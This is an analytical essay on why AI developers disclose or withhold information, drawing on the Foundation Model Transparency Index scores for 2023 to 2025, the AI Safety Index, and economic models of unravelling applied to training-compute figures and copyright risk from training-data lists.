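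Accuracy scores helped participants choose. With three lemons in the market, participants who saw the scores earned about 36 coins more per task than those who did not. A correct answer paid 30 coins, so this was a little over one extra correct answer per ten-decision task. With six lemons the gain was about 24 coins. With nine, three of the four systems with high scores were lemons, so the gain was only 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance. Full disclosure in that market raised earnings by about 91 coins.

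The researchers had also expected the scores to increase the use of AI, which did not happen. But unravelling doesn't require a larger market. A good seller only has to win customers from worse ones, and participants did move away from lemons when they could recognise them. The researchers suggest that the full-disclosure group may have delegated so little because of overconfidence, a liking for control and lingering distrust of AI.

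No participant saw a mix of systems with scores and systems whose developers had withheld them. Adding that condition would directly test whether people treat an AI developer's silence as bad news. Until someone runs that test, the best evidence on how people interpret a seller's silence comes from studies of number games, restaurants and salad dressing.

### Business buyers and everyone else

AI developers sell to two very different kinds of customer. A business buyer such as a bank or hospital has staff who can read technical documents, and it can make a contract conditional on answers about security, data handling and error rates. If a developer refuses to answer, the buyer can go elsewhere and will probably tell the developer why. It can also test the model on its own cases and renegotiate each year, which gives it some of the repeated feedback that made receivers in laboratory experiments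 more sceptical. Developers that focus on business customers also score higher on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, as one would expect if these buyers reward openness.

Business buyers are therefore the audience most likely to push developers towards full disclosure, but only of the facts they ask about. A hospital needs to know how often a model misreads a scan and has little reason to ask how many calculations went into training it. It also doesn't need the error rate to be public. A developer can satisfy its most sceptical large customers by giving them test results under a confidentiality agreement, without adding anything to its published documents. Disclosure to business customers can then be nearly complete while public disclosure collapses.

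Most individual users are closer to the customers who pay 60 regardless. A person choosing a chatbot sees the product, its price and perhaps a friend's recommendation. Los Angeles diners could see a county inspector's letter grade in the restaurant window, but a chatbot user would have to find a system card that may run to hundreds of pages and then know what was missing from it. A good safety result therefore brings few extra subscriptions to a developer that depends mainly on such users, so even a modest disclosure cost can outweigh the gain.

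These users could become more demanding without reading system cards themselves if a journalist or consumer group turned the contents and gaps into something as simple as a grade. The grade would have to appear where people choose a chatbot and show when a result is missing. In Los Angeles, a restaurant with a B grade could pass for an A by leaving its window empty, because customers could mistake it for one still waiting for inspection.

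## What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measured from 2023 to 2025

An AI developer's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index is the closest thing the industry has to a restaurant hygiene grade, though few people choosing a chatbot ever see it. A Stanford-led team has published three editions of the index, which together are the best available record of whether developers have become more or less open since 2023.

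### How the team scores a company

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about each company's flagship model. A company gets one point for each adequate disclosure. In the 2025 edition, 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as whether the developer names its five largest sources of licensed data. Another 30 cover the model itself, including whether the developer has published the level of risk at which it would hold a model back. The other 36, called "downstream" indicators, cover what happens after release, from usage statistics to a policy on whistleblowers.

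The index awards points for disclosure, so an embarrassing test result earns as much as a flattering one. It also weights every indicator equally. *A new Stanford index to assess the transparency of leading AI models* objected early on that a company could hide something important, such as its training data, lose only one point, and make it up on easier indicators. This is harder in the 2025 edition, which has 20 indicators about data.

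Two members of the team score every company on every indicator independently. In 2025 the scorers agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 pairs of scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. The team then sent each company its provisional scores and invited a reply. Many companies answered with emails, meetings and further disclosures, which raised the average score by 9.7 points and AI21 Labs' score by 19. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort its staff put into the process.

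To gather evidence, the team invites each company to write a report covering all 100 indicators, which can include facts the company has never published. If an important company declines, the team searches its public documents instead. In 2025 it also had an AI agent built on Claude do this search. On average, for each company, the agent found information that human searchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed information they had found on 8. People checked the agent's findings and decided every score.

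### Three editions

The October 2023 edition scored ten companies, which averaged 37. The May 2024 edition scored 14, and the average rose to 58. The December 2025 edition scored 13, and the average fell to 40.69 (given as 40 in the paper and 41 on Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in any edition. Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney tied for last that year with 14.

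| Company | Main customers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Author of 2025 report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | businesses | – | 64 | 95 | company |
| Writer | businesses | – | 56 | 72 | company |
| AI21 Labs | businesses | 25 | 75 | 66 | company |
| Anthropic | both | 36 | 51 | 46 | index team |
| Google | both | 40 | 47 | 41 | company |
| Amazon | businesses | 12 | 41 | 39 | company |
| OpenAI | both | 48 | 49 | 35 | company |
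| DeepSeek | both | – | – | 32 | index team |
| Meta | consumers | 54 | 60 | 31 | company |
| Alibaba | both | – | – | 26 | index team |
| Mistral | both | – | 55 | 18 | index team |
| Midjourney | consumers | – | – | 14 | index team |
| xAI | both | – | – | 14 | index team |

Mistral's score fell 37 points between 2024 and 2025, Meta's fell 29 and OpenAI's fell 14. Among the six companies that have appeared in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, and last and second-to-last in 2025.

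### Why scores rose in 2024

The questions and the standard for earning a point were the same in 2024 as in 2023. The main change was that the team asked the companies for answers in 2024, whereas in 2023 it had searched the web for them. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. These disclosures added 14.2 points to the average score, roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise. The rest probably reflects a different list of companies, newer models, and documents that the searchers had overlooked in 2023. In 2025 the AI agent found a lot that people had missed, so the first edition may well have scored companies too low.

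The Foundation Model Transparency Index assessed AI21 Labs on the same model, Jurassic-2, in both editions, and the company's score rose from 25 to 75 in about six months. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process. OpenAI, whose model also stayed the same, gained one point.

The theory of unravelling doesn't easily explain this. If publishing had no drawbacks and customers had been sceptical, AI21 would have released these facts before anybody asked. The drawbacks can't have been very large either, because a request from some academics was enough to outweigh them. The most likely explanation is that the request made publishing slightly easier and slightly more worthwhile. Bommasani and colleagues note that at a large developer, lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives all have to agree on a release, and a fixed list of questions with a deadline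 gives them a reason to do so. The index also gave the companies an audience. Some developers told the team that they took part because their customers wanted to know how transparent their products were.

The scores overstate how revealing some of the new facts were. The largest group of new facts concerned the workers who write or label training examples, and several companies earned their points by stating that they used no outside workers for this. Still, Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) records improvements at all eight companies that had also appeared in 2023, which is hard to attribute to the way one topic was scored.

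### How much of the 2025 fall is real

The average score fell 17 points in a year and a half, and about 11 of those points came from changes in the list of companies. Nine of the 14 companies from 2024 were scored again in 2025, and their average fell from 55.3 to 49.2, which accounts for the other 6 or so points. The five that dropped out had averaged about 63, and they included BigCode, an open research project whose 85 had been the top score. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

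That 6-point fall also depends heavily on a few companies whose scores rose or fell a lot. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16. Without Meta and Mistral, the average for the other seven companies rose slightly, from 54.7 to 56.3. Without IBM, the average for the other eight fell by almost 11 points. AI21, Anthropic, Google and Amazon each lost between 2 and 9 points, less than the average company gained in 2025 by replying to its provisional scores, so I would not read much into changes of that size.

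Most of the questions also changed in 2025. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team rewrote, split or merged earlier ones to make the other 36. Many of the changes made points harder to earn. In 2024 a developer could get a point for almost any clear description of what its model could do. The team decided that answers such as "text generation" were not useful, so in 2025 it asked for the specific abilities that the developer had trained for in the later stages. A few changes made points easier to earn. Companies now have to name only their five largest data sources instead of all of them, and they can earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the figure and naming the supplier. On balance the test got harder, and a company that disclosed the same things in both years would probably have lost points.

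All 14 companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but only 7 did in 2025. Those 7 averaged 54, while the six companies that the index team researched itself averaged 25. Part of that gap arises because the team could use only public information, whereas companies could disclose new facts in their own reports. But companies that decline to write a report also seem to be less open in general. Wan and colleagues checked six indicators that depend on something already public, such as terms of use or published code. Companies that had written reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, and the others 3.5. This gap is proportionally smaller than the one in total scores, which suggests that the method of reporting strongly affects a company's score.

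Among companies that wrote their own reports, the average score fell from 58 to 54, though the later test was harder. But the 7 that still took part were presumably among the more willing to disclose, so this comparison makes the industry look more transparent than it is.

Some of the losses reflect less disclosure, however the scores are interpreted. Meta had listed the kinds of harmful content that Llama 2 should refuse to produce, but did not do so for Llama 4. It also published no technical report for Llama 4 (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, 2025). OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained how reviewers and automated systems caught people who misused the model, but the card for its later model o3 had very little on the subject. In 2024 Mistral submitted a report on a model whose weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) anyone could download. In 2025 it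 submitted no report, and the Index team scored a model whose weights Mistral does not release. Mistral lost all 15 of its upstream points, partly because it had become less open with the public and partly just because the report was missing.

I find the fall in participation more informative than the fall in the average score, because it does not depend on how the team worded its questions. In 2024 the team contacted 19 developers and 14 agreed to report, or 74 per cent. In 2025 it contacted 23 and 7 agreed, or 30 per cent. Microsoft, which had taken part in 2024, declined in 2025, as did Apple, Nvidia and Cohere. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

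A company loses very little by refusing to submit a report. Of the 16 companies that submitted none, the team scored six anyway because they were too important to leave out, but the other ten don't appear in the results. Microsoft, for example, has no score in the 2025 table, which is much less damaging than a low one. Sceptical readers would treat the absence as a bad sign, but only if they knew that the team had asked for a report.

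### Which companies score higher

In 2025, business-focused companies averaged 68, hybrid companies averaged 30, and the two consumer-focused companies averaged 22.5. The team classified a company as consumer-focused if it offered a mobile app in Google's app store but no direct service for software developers, business-focused if it offered only the developer service, and hybrid if it offered both. The gap was widest for upstream information, where the business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the rest.

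Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers need more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. This fits the theory about attentive buyers. The business-focused companies also had an advantage because all four wrote their own reports, while only three of the other nine companies did. But among companies that wrote their own reports, the business-focused group still leads by 68 to 36.

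The lead depends on IBM, Writer and AI21, since Amazon scored only 39. The group may also look more open in public than it is, because business-focused developers that prefer to answer customers privately may be missing from the sample. One of the companies that declined to take part in 2025 argued that this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies like it.

Wan and colleagues disclose that Stanford's research centre has partnerships with IBM and Google, and say these ties did not affect the results. Because the scoring is yes-or-no and the reports are published, readers can check IBM's points one by one.

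Companies that release their model's weights also tend to score higher, averaging 50 compared with 35 for the others. Most of this gap comes from IBM and AI21. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much better known, scored about 30 each. But on four indicators about the model itself, such as its size and design, all five open developers earned at least three points. Writer was the only closed developer to do so, and Amazon, Google and OpenAI earned none. Anyone who downloads the weights can work out much of this information, so an open developer has little to gain by withholding it.

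The five large American developers in the 2025 index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the safety of the most advanced models, had similar scores. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. DeepSeek was the only other company to score in that range.

Some members also received similar marks on individual indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators, and OpenAI earned a point that Anthropic did not on only two. Amazon and Google matched on 82. Two companies that disclose almost nothing will also match on most indicators. Midjourney and xAI, at 14 points each, would match on at least 72 even if they had no disclosures in common. But for companies with the scores of Anthropic and OpenAI, 85 matches is well above the roughly 51 expected by chance if every indicator were equally easy.

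Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members publish. They suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. Their explanation sounds right to me, though Meta fits it less well than the others. No other member matched Meta on more than 68 indicators, and Meta's score has been falling towards the bottom of the table.

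### Company choice or different incentives

In a Stanford HAI article, four members of the index team attribute current practice mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, "rather than industry-wide incentives". They base this on the spread of scores. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Companies could not have differed this much if lawsuits and competition had forced the whole industry either to stay silent or to disclose.

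An economist would accept this but reply that incentives can differ between companies. Suppose two developers both have models with a safety level of 80, and buyers who read disclosures value a silent developer at 40. One sells to banks, which read every disclosure, and publishing costs it 5. It gains 40 by publishing, for a net gain of 35. The other sells to individuals, only one in ten of whom read disclosures, and publishing costs it 30 because it has more to fear from rivals and lawyers. It would gain 4 on average, for a net loss of 26. The first publishes and the second doesn't, although their models are equally safe and their managers care equally about transparency. The theory therefore predicts a wide spread of scores whenever costs and customers differ widely.

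The pattern across topics supports the economist's view that companies disclose what benefits them. All 13 companies publish their terms of use, a log of changes to the model, and rules on who may use it and for what. Terms of use can help a company defend itself in court, and a change log makes the product easier to build on. Companies earned only 27 per cent of the upstream points on average, against 49 per cent of the downstream ones. The upstream topics include data and compute, where publishing is most likely to help a rival or a plaintiff. The companies' explanations are consistent with this view. Google gave different reasons for withholding different kinds of information, including trade secrets and the lack of a standard method for measuring environmental effects, and Anthropic replied on 27 indicators that the information was proprietary. These explanations are weak evidence, because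 a company with something to hide would offer them too.

The best evidence that disclosure depends on company choice is how quickly some scores moved. IBM and Meta were 4 points apart in 2024 and 64 apart in 2025. Even allowing for the index's new questions, their customers and legal risks can't have changed enough in a year and a half to explain that. IBM and Amazon, both large, established companies that sell AI to businesses, were 56 points apart in 2025.

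But IBM's enthusiasm for disclosure may be partly commercial. It advertises its Granite models as trustworthy and contrasts them with models that other companies trained on pirated data, so a score of 95 is good marketing. With only 13 companies in the index, nobody can tell whether they disclose because they value openness or because their market rewards it. My guess is that incentives explain most of the pattern across topics, and that choice explains a good part of the difference between companies with similar businesses.

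### The AI Safety Index

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. It assessed the models that were flagships in May 2025, such as o3 and Claude 4, so it does not cover the much longer system cards of 2026 or most effects of new disclosure laws.

A more recent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition came out in July. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts give nine companies letter grades on 37 indicators, using public documents and a voluntary company survey. Ten indicators concern information sharing, and the rest cover what companies do, such as how they assess risks and whom they hold accountable.

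Eight companies appear in both indices:

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 | Information sharing, 2026 | Overall safety grade, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 46 | B+ | C+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the safety index) | 41 | B- | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | B- | C |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D- | F |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | D | D- |
| Mistral | 18 | D- | F |
| xAI | 14 | D | F |

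The same three companies lead both indices, and information sharing was the best of each company's six grades. The indices differ most on DeepSeek, probably because the transparency index rewards technical detail about how a developer built its model, while the institute's panel looks for evidence of safety. Overall grades were slightly worse than the previous winter's. Of the eight companies the panel graded both times, four fell, one rose and three stayed the same.

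*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) says that five leading companies answered the institute's survey for the first time in December 2025, the same month the Stanford team reported its drop in participation. Cumming, who works for the institute, presents this as a win for transparency. It does at least show that developers had not stopped answering outsiders altogether. They may find questions about safety policies easier to answer than questions about data and compute.

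Letter grades rely more on judgement than yes-or-no indicators do, and a panel that works mostly from public evidence can't easily tell a company that does nothing about a risk from one that keeps quiet about what it does. Both are likely to get a low grade, so the panel in effect infers the worst from silence on the public's behalf. But it doesn't cover IBM, Writer or AI21. Someone who read only the safety index would conclude that Anthropic is the most open developer, although those three companies had each beaten it by at least 20 points on the transparency index.

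## Training compute and the cost of informing rivals

A developer can publish its training-compute figure in one line. Unlike a list of the books in the training data, the figure gives little basis for a lawsuit, so any harm to the developer from publishing it probably comes from what rivals learn. In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed how harm of this kind stops unravelling partway.

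### A fixed cost

In Verrecchia's model, a manager knows what the firm is worth and wants its share price to be as high as possible today. He can keep quiet or reveal the true value at a fixed cost, which may be an auditor's fee or the damage a competitor does with the information. Investors know about the cost and expect managers to hide bad news, but some managers still do better by keeping quiet.

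Suijs (1999), in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, works through the case where all values in a range are equally likely. To apply it to AI, give each developer a number from 0 to 100 for how much its compute figure would impress customers and investors, and let c be the disclosure cost. A developer at the disclosure threshold t keeps t − c if it publishes. If it stays silent, buyers value it at the average of everyone below t, which is t/2. The threshold is where the two are equal:

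t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

With a cost of 10, the bottom fifth of developers stay silent and buyers value each of them at 10. A developer at 15 knows that buyers undervalue it, but proving its true level would leave it with only 5 after the cost. With a cost of 25, half of developers stay silent. With a cost of 50 or more, the threshold reaches the top of the scale and nobody publishes.

However much disclosure helps rivals, the developers that publish their training compute are the ones with the most impressive figures, so if any developer discloses, the one with the highest figure should be among them.

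### The biggest training runs

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies earned on average 26 per cent of the points for the nine indicators, out of 100, that concern compute. These indicators cover the amount of computation used in the final training run and in the whole project, including experiments; how long the final run took, what hardware it used and who owned it; how the company divides its compute between teams; and the final run's energy use, carbon emissions and water use.

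| Company | Share of compute points, 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| IBM, Writer | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 44% |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 22% |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 11% |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0% |

IBM and Writer account for most of that average. The other eleven companies earned 12 points in total, seven of them for naming the company that supplied the computers. Amazon and Google, which run two of the world's largest cloud businesses, each earned only that point.

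Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training run used. Wan and colleagues report that several companies had revealed such figures for the first time in 2024, but AI21 Labs was among those that stopped. They also compared the scores with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most compute.

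IBM and Writer spend far less on training than the secretive companies. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its own model at $7 million to $8 million. According to Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That sum covers the whole company, including the cost of serving customers, rather than a single model. But it is nearly a thousand times what IBM spent on Granite, and no plausible accounting would close the gap.

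Size can't be the whole explanation, because Midjourney and Mistral also scored zero and both train at a far smaller scale than Anthropic. Still, a fixed cost of disclosure can't explain why two small developers publish everything while the largest publish nothing.

Alternatively, a large compute figure may not be good news, since investors could prefer a developer that reached the same ability with fewer calculations. The biggest spenders would then be staying silent for the same reason other firms hide poor results, and the efficient developers should be the ones to disclose. DeepSeek's case may support this explanation, as it became famous for training cheaply, came third on compute, and disclosed both its hardware and the length of its final run. But investors also put money into companies because of how much computing capacity they control, so the largest developers are unlikely to be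 embarrassed by the size of their training runs.

### A cost that starts at the top

A better fix is to let the cost of disclosure depend on the number disclosed. No competitor will change its plans after learning how much compute IBM used for a $10 million model, but one might well do so after learning how much went into the best model in the world.

Suppose that developers can publish any figure up to 60 for free, and that publishing a figure above 60 costs 60, because only then does a rival find the information worth acting on. Call the value buyers put on a silent developer s. Developers below s stay silent, as always. A developer at 100 would keep only 40 after the cost, so as long as s is more than 40, everyone above 60 stays silent too. The silent group then consists of everyone from 0 to s and everyone from 60 to 100, and s must be the average of that group:

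s = (s²/2 + 3,200) / (s + 40).

The solution is about 49.4, so only developers between 49.4 and 60 publish, about one in ten. The best and worst developers both stay silent, and even buyers who understand the situation perfectly can't tell them apart. The sceptical inference from silence therefore fails.

The economist Alfred Wagenhofer built a model like this in 1990, with a rival that attacks only if it believes the firm's value is above some cut-off. Suijs then combined Wagenhofer's rival and Verrecchia's fixed cost in one model and found that they reinforce each other. If every developer in the example also pays 10 to publish, the few that were still publishing stop. A developer worth 60 would keep 50 after publishing, which is what buyers would pay for it if no developer published.

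| Cost of publishing | Who publishes | Value of a silent developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 for everyone | 20 to 100 | 10 |
| 50 for everyone | nobody | 50 |
| 60, only above 60 | 49.4 to 60 | 49.4 |
| 10 for everyone, plus 60 above 60 | nobody | 50 |

In the third case, the developers near the top stay silent only if publishing a figure above 60 does them a lot of harm. If the harm were only 30, they would still publish, the average of the silent group would fall, more would publish, and so on down to the bottom. The harm has to be at least about 42, which is more than two-fifths of the distance between the worst developer and the best. So competition explains the largest developers' silence only if publishing a compute figure does them serious damage.

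The other is that the silence isn't inevitable. Bertomeu and colleagues prove that full disclosure can survive as long as no firm's disclosure cost exceeds its value, and the example just meets that condition. If buyers valued every silent developer at zero, even a developer at 61 would rather disclose, paying 60 and keeping 1. But this outcome is fragile. If buyers value silent developers at 1 instead, developers between 60 and 61 prefer to keep quiet, and because they are good developers, they raise the silent group's average to about 30. That draws in everyone up to 90, which raises the average to 45, and this reverse unravelling soon ends with the average at 49.4. Bertomeu and colleagues argue more formally that when a market has several possible outcomes of this sort, we should expect the one with the least disclosure, because silent firms would all gain from persuading investors to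 judge their silence more favourably.

### What OpenAI said in 2023

In 2020, OpenAI published the training compute of GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's training compute, size, hardware, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The report did include graphs in which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, but they showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, not in FLOP.

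The GPT-4 technical report cites competition and safety as reasons for withholding a long list of details, including training compute, but these reasons don't apply equally well to every item. Knowing how much compute another developer used is much less useful to a competitor than knowing its training method, which the competitor could copy. The safety reason for withholding compute is weaker still. Someone who wants to build a dangerous model gains very little from knowing GPT-4's training compute, although publishing it might conceivably push competitors to spend more and move faster.

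The competitive reason is stronger, and an argument for publishing the number helps show why. *AI leaders say they want transparency*, which Bachler (2026) wrote with two colleagues for Our World in Data, argues that the public needs compute figures to tell how much of AI's progress comes from larger training runs and how much from "know-how", or better ways to design and train models. Larger runs need chip factories and power stations that take years to build, so progress that depends on them could slow down, while know-how has no such limits. A rival would want to know the same thing, because it could respond to a lead built on compute by buying more chips, and to one built on know-how by hiring the competitor's researchers or looking harder for better methods. Any version of the figure that helps the public would therefore also inform competitors.

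A laboratory experiment gives this some support. *Voluntary disclosure under imperfect competition* put participants in charge of one of two competing producers and gave them private information about costs. They disclosed bad news about industry-wide costs but withheld good news, which would have encouraged the competitor to produce more. News that a certain amount of compute is enough to reach a certain ability is good news for the whole industry.

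### What rivals can already work out

A disclosure cost depends on how much the disclosure adds to what rivals already know. Rivals can start with Epoch AI, which tracks more than 3,700 models. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes how Epoch AI estimates training compute when the developer hasn't disclosed it. If the model's design and the amount of training data are public, Epoch AI counts the operations. Otherwise it estimates compute from the chips used and how long they ran, or from the cost of training. Without any of this information, it may compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known.

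Epoch AI grades estimates of training compute by reliability, and gives each grade a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. A "confident" estimate, such as one based on a technical paper that gives the number of chips and days, should be within a factor of 3. A "likely" estimate, which might be based on a detailed leak or an engineer's remark on a podcast, should be within a factor of 10. A "speculative" estimate should be within a factor of 31, so if it is 10²⁶ FLOP, the true value could be as low as 3 × 10²⁴ or as high as 3 × 10²⁷. That range is too wide for comparing two competing models or for a regulator deciding whether a model exceeds a FLOP threshold.

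Even estimates of training compute are often unavailable. Ritchie (2026), one of Bachler's co-authors, notes in the summary *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half of the models have no estimate, and that most of those are leading models. No developer reported its own figure for any model on the article's timeline of leading models, and there are hardly any outside estimates for the past year.

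Financial figures don't show how much compute a developer used to train a model. Investors can now see that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but even the total cost of a single model is a poor guide to the cost of its final training run. Wan and colleagues estimate that the final run took about 20 per cent of IBM's budget for Granite and about 80 per cent of Writer's for its model, so someone who knew only the totals could be wrong about the final run by a factor of four.

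A compute figure would therefore add a lot to the public record, but competing developers already know far more than the public does. They have trained similar models, so they can do Epoch AI's comparison of test scores with much better data. They also hire each other's staff and buy chips from the same few suppliers. OpenAI's estimate of the compute used in Anthropic's last training run is presumably off by much less than a factor of 31, though outsiders can't say how accurate it is.

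For disclosure to hurt a developer, rivals must also be able to act on the compute figure. In Suijs's model, a firm gains from silence only if it stops the rival from acting. In some versions, the rival concludes from silence alone that the firm is strong and acts anyway, so silence doesn't help. The largest AI developers seem to be in a similar position. They already assume that their competitors are training at enormous scale, and they are already buying chips about as fast as they can. It is hard to name a decision that OpenAI would change if it learned Anthropic's exact figure, except perhaps how to divide its capacity between large training runs and research. Smaller developers and those in China would probably learn more, because they have fewer chips and need to know what scale to aim for.

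The secrecy argument also doesn't easily explain why, on Ritchie's timeline, developers haven't published training compute figures for their old models. Verrecchia suggested that the cost of informing rivals fades, which would lead a firm to delay disclosure and then make it. Rivals gain almost nothing from knowing the compute of a model that has since been replaced two or three times, so developers worried only about competition should publish it.

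Informing rivals about training compute does hurt a developer, but probably not enough for the model to explain the silence by that alone. Developers may also stay silent because they gain nothing from disclosing, since hardly any customers ask about training compute and investors can look at spending instead.

### Costs that outsiders can't see

In the examples so far, buyers know what publishing would cost the developer. In reality, only the developer has a good idea how much a rival would learn from its figure. Bertomeu and colleagues (October 2026) treat the cost as random and known only to the firm. In that model, a silent firm may have bad news, or good news that is too costly to reveal.

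For example, if publishing costs every developer 10, four in five publish. Now suppose that nine developers in ten can publish for free, while the tenth would lose 100, and that buyers can't tell which is which. The average cost is still 10. But the high-cost developers stay silent even when their figures are excellent, so buyers value a silent developer at about 24 instead of 10. Developers that can publish for free then also stay silent if their figures are below 24, and only about 68 per cent of all developers publish. Bertomeu and colleagues prove a more general version for costs that follow a bell curve. More uncertainty about costs means less disclosure when the average cost is low enough or the uncertainty is high enough.

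They also fit the model to data on whether American companies published earnings forecasts, using 19,060 yearly observations. The estimated cost of publishing had a standard deviation more than twice its average. Taken literally, the estimates imply that in about a third of cases publishing was a benefit in itself, as it may be for IBM when it advertises its openness. They also imply that a silent company's earnings were only about a tenth of a standard deviation below what analysts expected, so investors would have been wrong to assume the worst. These numbers depend on the model being right, and in particular on the assumption that a company's cost is unrelated to how well it is doing. For AI that assumption is doubtful, because the developers with the most impressive training runs probably have the most to lose.

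### The promises of 2026

Researchers have been asking for compute figures for years. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* summarised an appeal in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM* for machine-learning researchers to report their compute, and offered a calculator for working it out. Like Bachler, it argued that these figures help separate the effects of scale from those of better algorithms. It added that they give regulators something concrete to base rules on.

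By late 2026 the heads of the two leading developers had made the request harder to refuse. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that the company wanted "to really overcommunicate and be extremely transparent". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in an essay the same month that "the public deserves to know what is going on". In December Our World in Data quoted both men and argued that companies should have to report the compute used to train each model. Ritchie stresses that developers have little excuse for delay. They already have their compute figures, partly because regulators require them, and could publish them the same day, while reporting security incidents or explaining risk tests takes time to organise.

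Neither of the quoted promises mentions compute, and both are close to cheap talk, since nobody can show that a company has failed to be "extremely transparent". A request for one specific number is therefore a good test of them, because everyone can see whether the company provides it.

Companies count FLOP differently, so one reader objected to Ritchie that their figures wouldn't be comparable, but the differences are far smaller than the error in a speculative estimate. Some developers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others as two, a factor of 2 that Epoch AI already corrects for. Epoch AI doesn't correct for the precision of the arithmetic, which also varies.

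A developer that fears informing its rivals could also round its published training compute to the nearest power of ten. Outsiders would then know the figure to within a factor of about 3, as close as Epoch AI's most confident estimates, and a well-informed competitor would learn almost nothing it hadn't already guessed.

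## Training data and the cost of legal exposure

A developer that publishes a list of its training data cannot protect itself by rounding, as it could with a compute figure, because each source is either on the list or missing from it. If authors own the copyright in what a listed source contains, they can learn from the list whom to sue. Publishing compute figures could do the most harm to the developers with the most impressive ones, while publishing training data could do the most harm to those with the worst news to disclose, such as a developer that copied its books from a pirate website.

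Under US copyright law, a developer's legal exposure from disclosing its training data grows with the number of works it lists. Authors who registered a work in time can claim statutory damages instead of proving what they lost. These are normally at least $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the copying was wilful. For 482,000 books, about the number in the largest settlement so far, the total would be between about $360 million and $72 billion.

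### Suspicion and evidence

Suppose a developer copied 100,000 books from a pirate website, and everyone who follows the industry has guessed it. The developer loses $50 million in customers and goodwill as a result, but no court will award damages based on a guess. Suppose also that the books' authors have a 10 per cent chance of winning $3,000 a book, or $300 million in all, if the developer doesn't publish a list of the books, and an 80 per cent chance if it does.

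| What the developer does | Lost reputation | Expected damages | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays silent | $50 million | $30 million | $80 million |
| Publishes the list | $50 million | $240 million | $290 million |

The developer stays silent, and would do so even if honesty won back all the lost goodwill. The audience correctly draws the sceptical inference but gets no disclosure. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, a seller loses nothing by confirming what buyers have already worked out, whereas here confirming it would cost the developer $210 million.

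A list of training books raises authors' chances in a US lawsuit because a judge can dismiss the case early if the complaint lacks the facts to make it plausible, and because each author has to show that the developer copied that author's work. The list may also show that the developer knew where the books came from. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' group, argued in a court brief that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against a claim of fair use, the exception in US law that permits some copying without permission.

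The 10 per cent chance is the least reliable figure in the example. Authors can sue without a list, and if their case survives the early stages, the court can order the developer to hand over its records (discovery). If discovery raised the authors' chance to 60 per cent, silence would cost $230 million, only $60 million less than publishing. Silence therefore helps a developer least when authors are going to sue anyway.

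If publishing carried a legal cost only for the worst developers, customers would still be fairly well informed. Suppose the levels of the five developers, from 20 to 100, now measure how clean customers would judge their training data to be. If only the developers at 20 and 40 used pirated books, and each would lose 50 in court by publishing, the other three publish and customers can tell that the silent ones have bad data. But suppose courts might also punish ordinary copying from the web, so that publishing costs 35 for every developer except the one at 100, which licensed everything. The developer at 80 would keep only 45 if it published, but would get 50 by staying silent, because customers would judge it by the average of the four silent developers.

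| Who faces a legal cost | Who publishes | What buyers pay a silent developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 40, 60, 80 and 100 | 20 |
| 20 and 40 (cost of 50) | 60, 80 and 100 | 30 |
| Everyone but 100 (cost of 35) | 100 | 50 |

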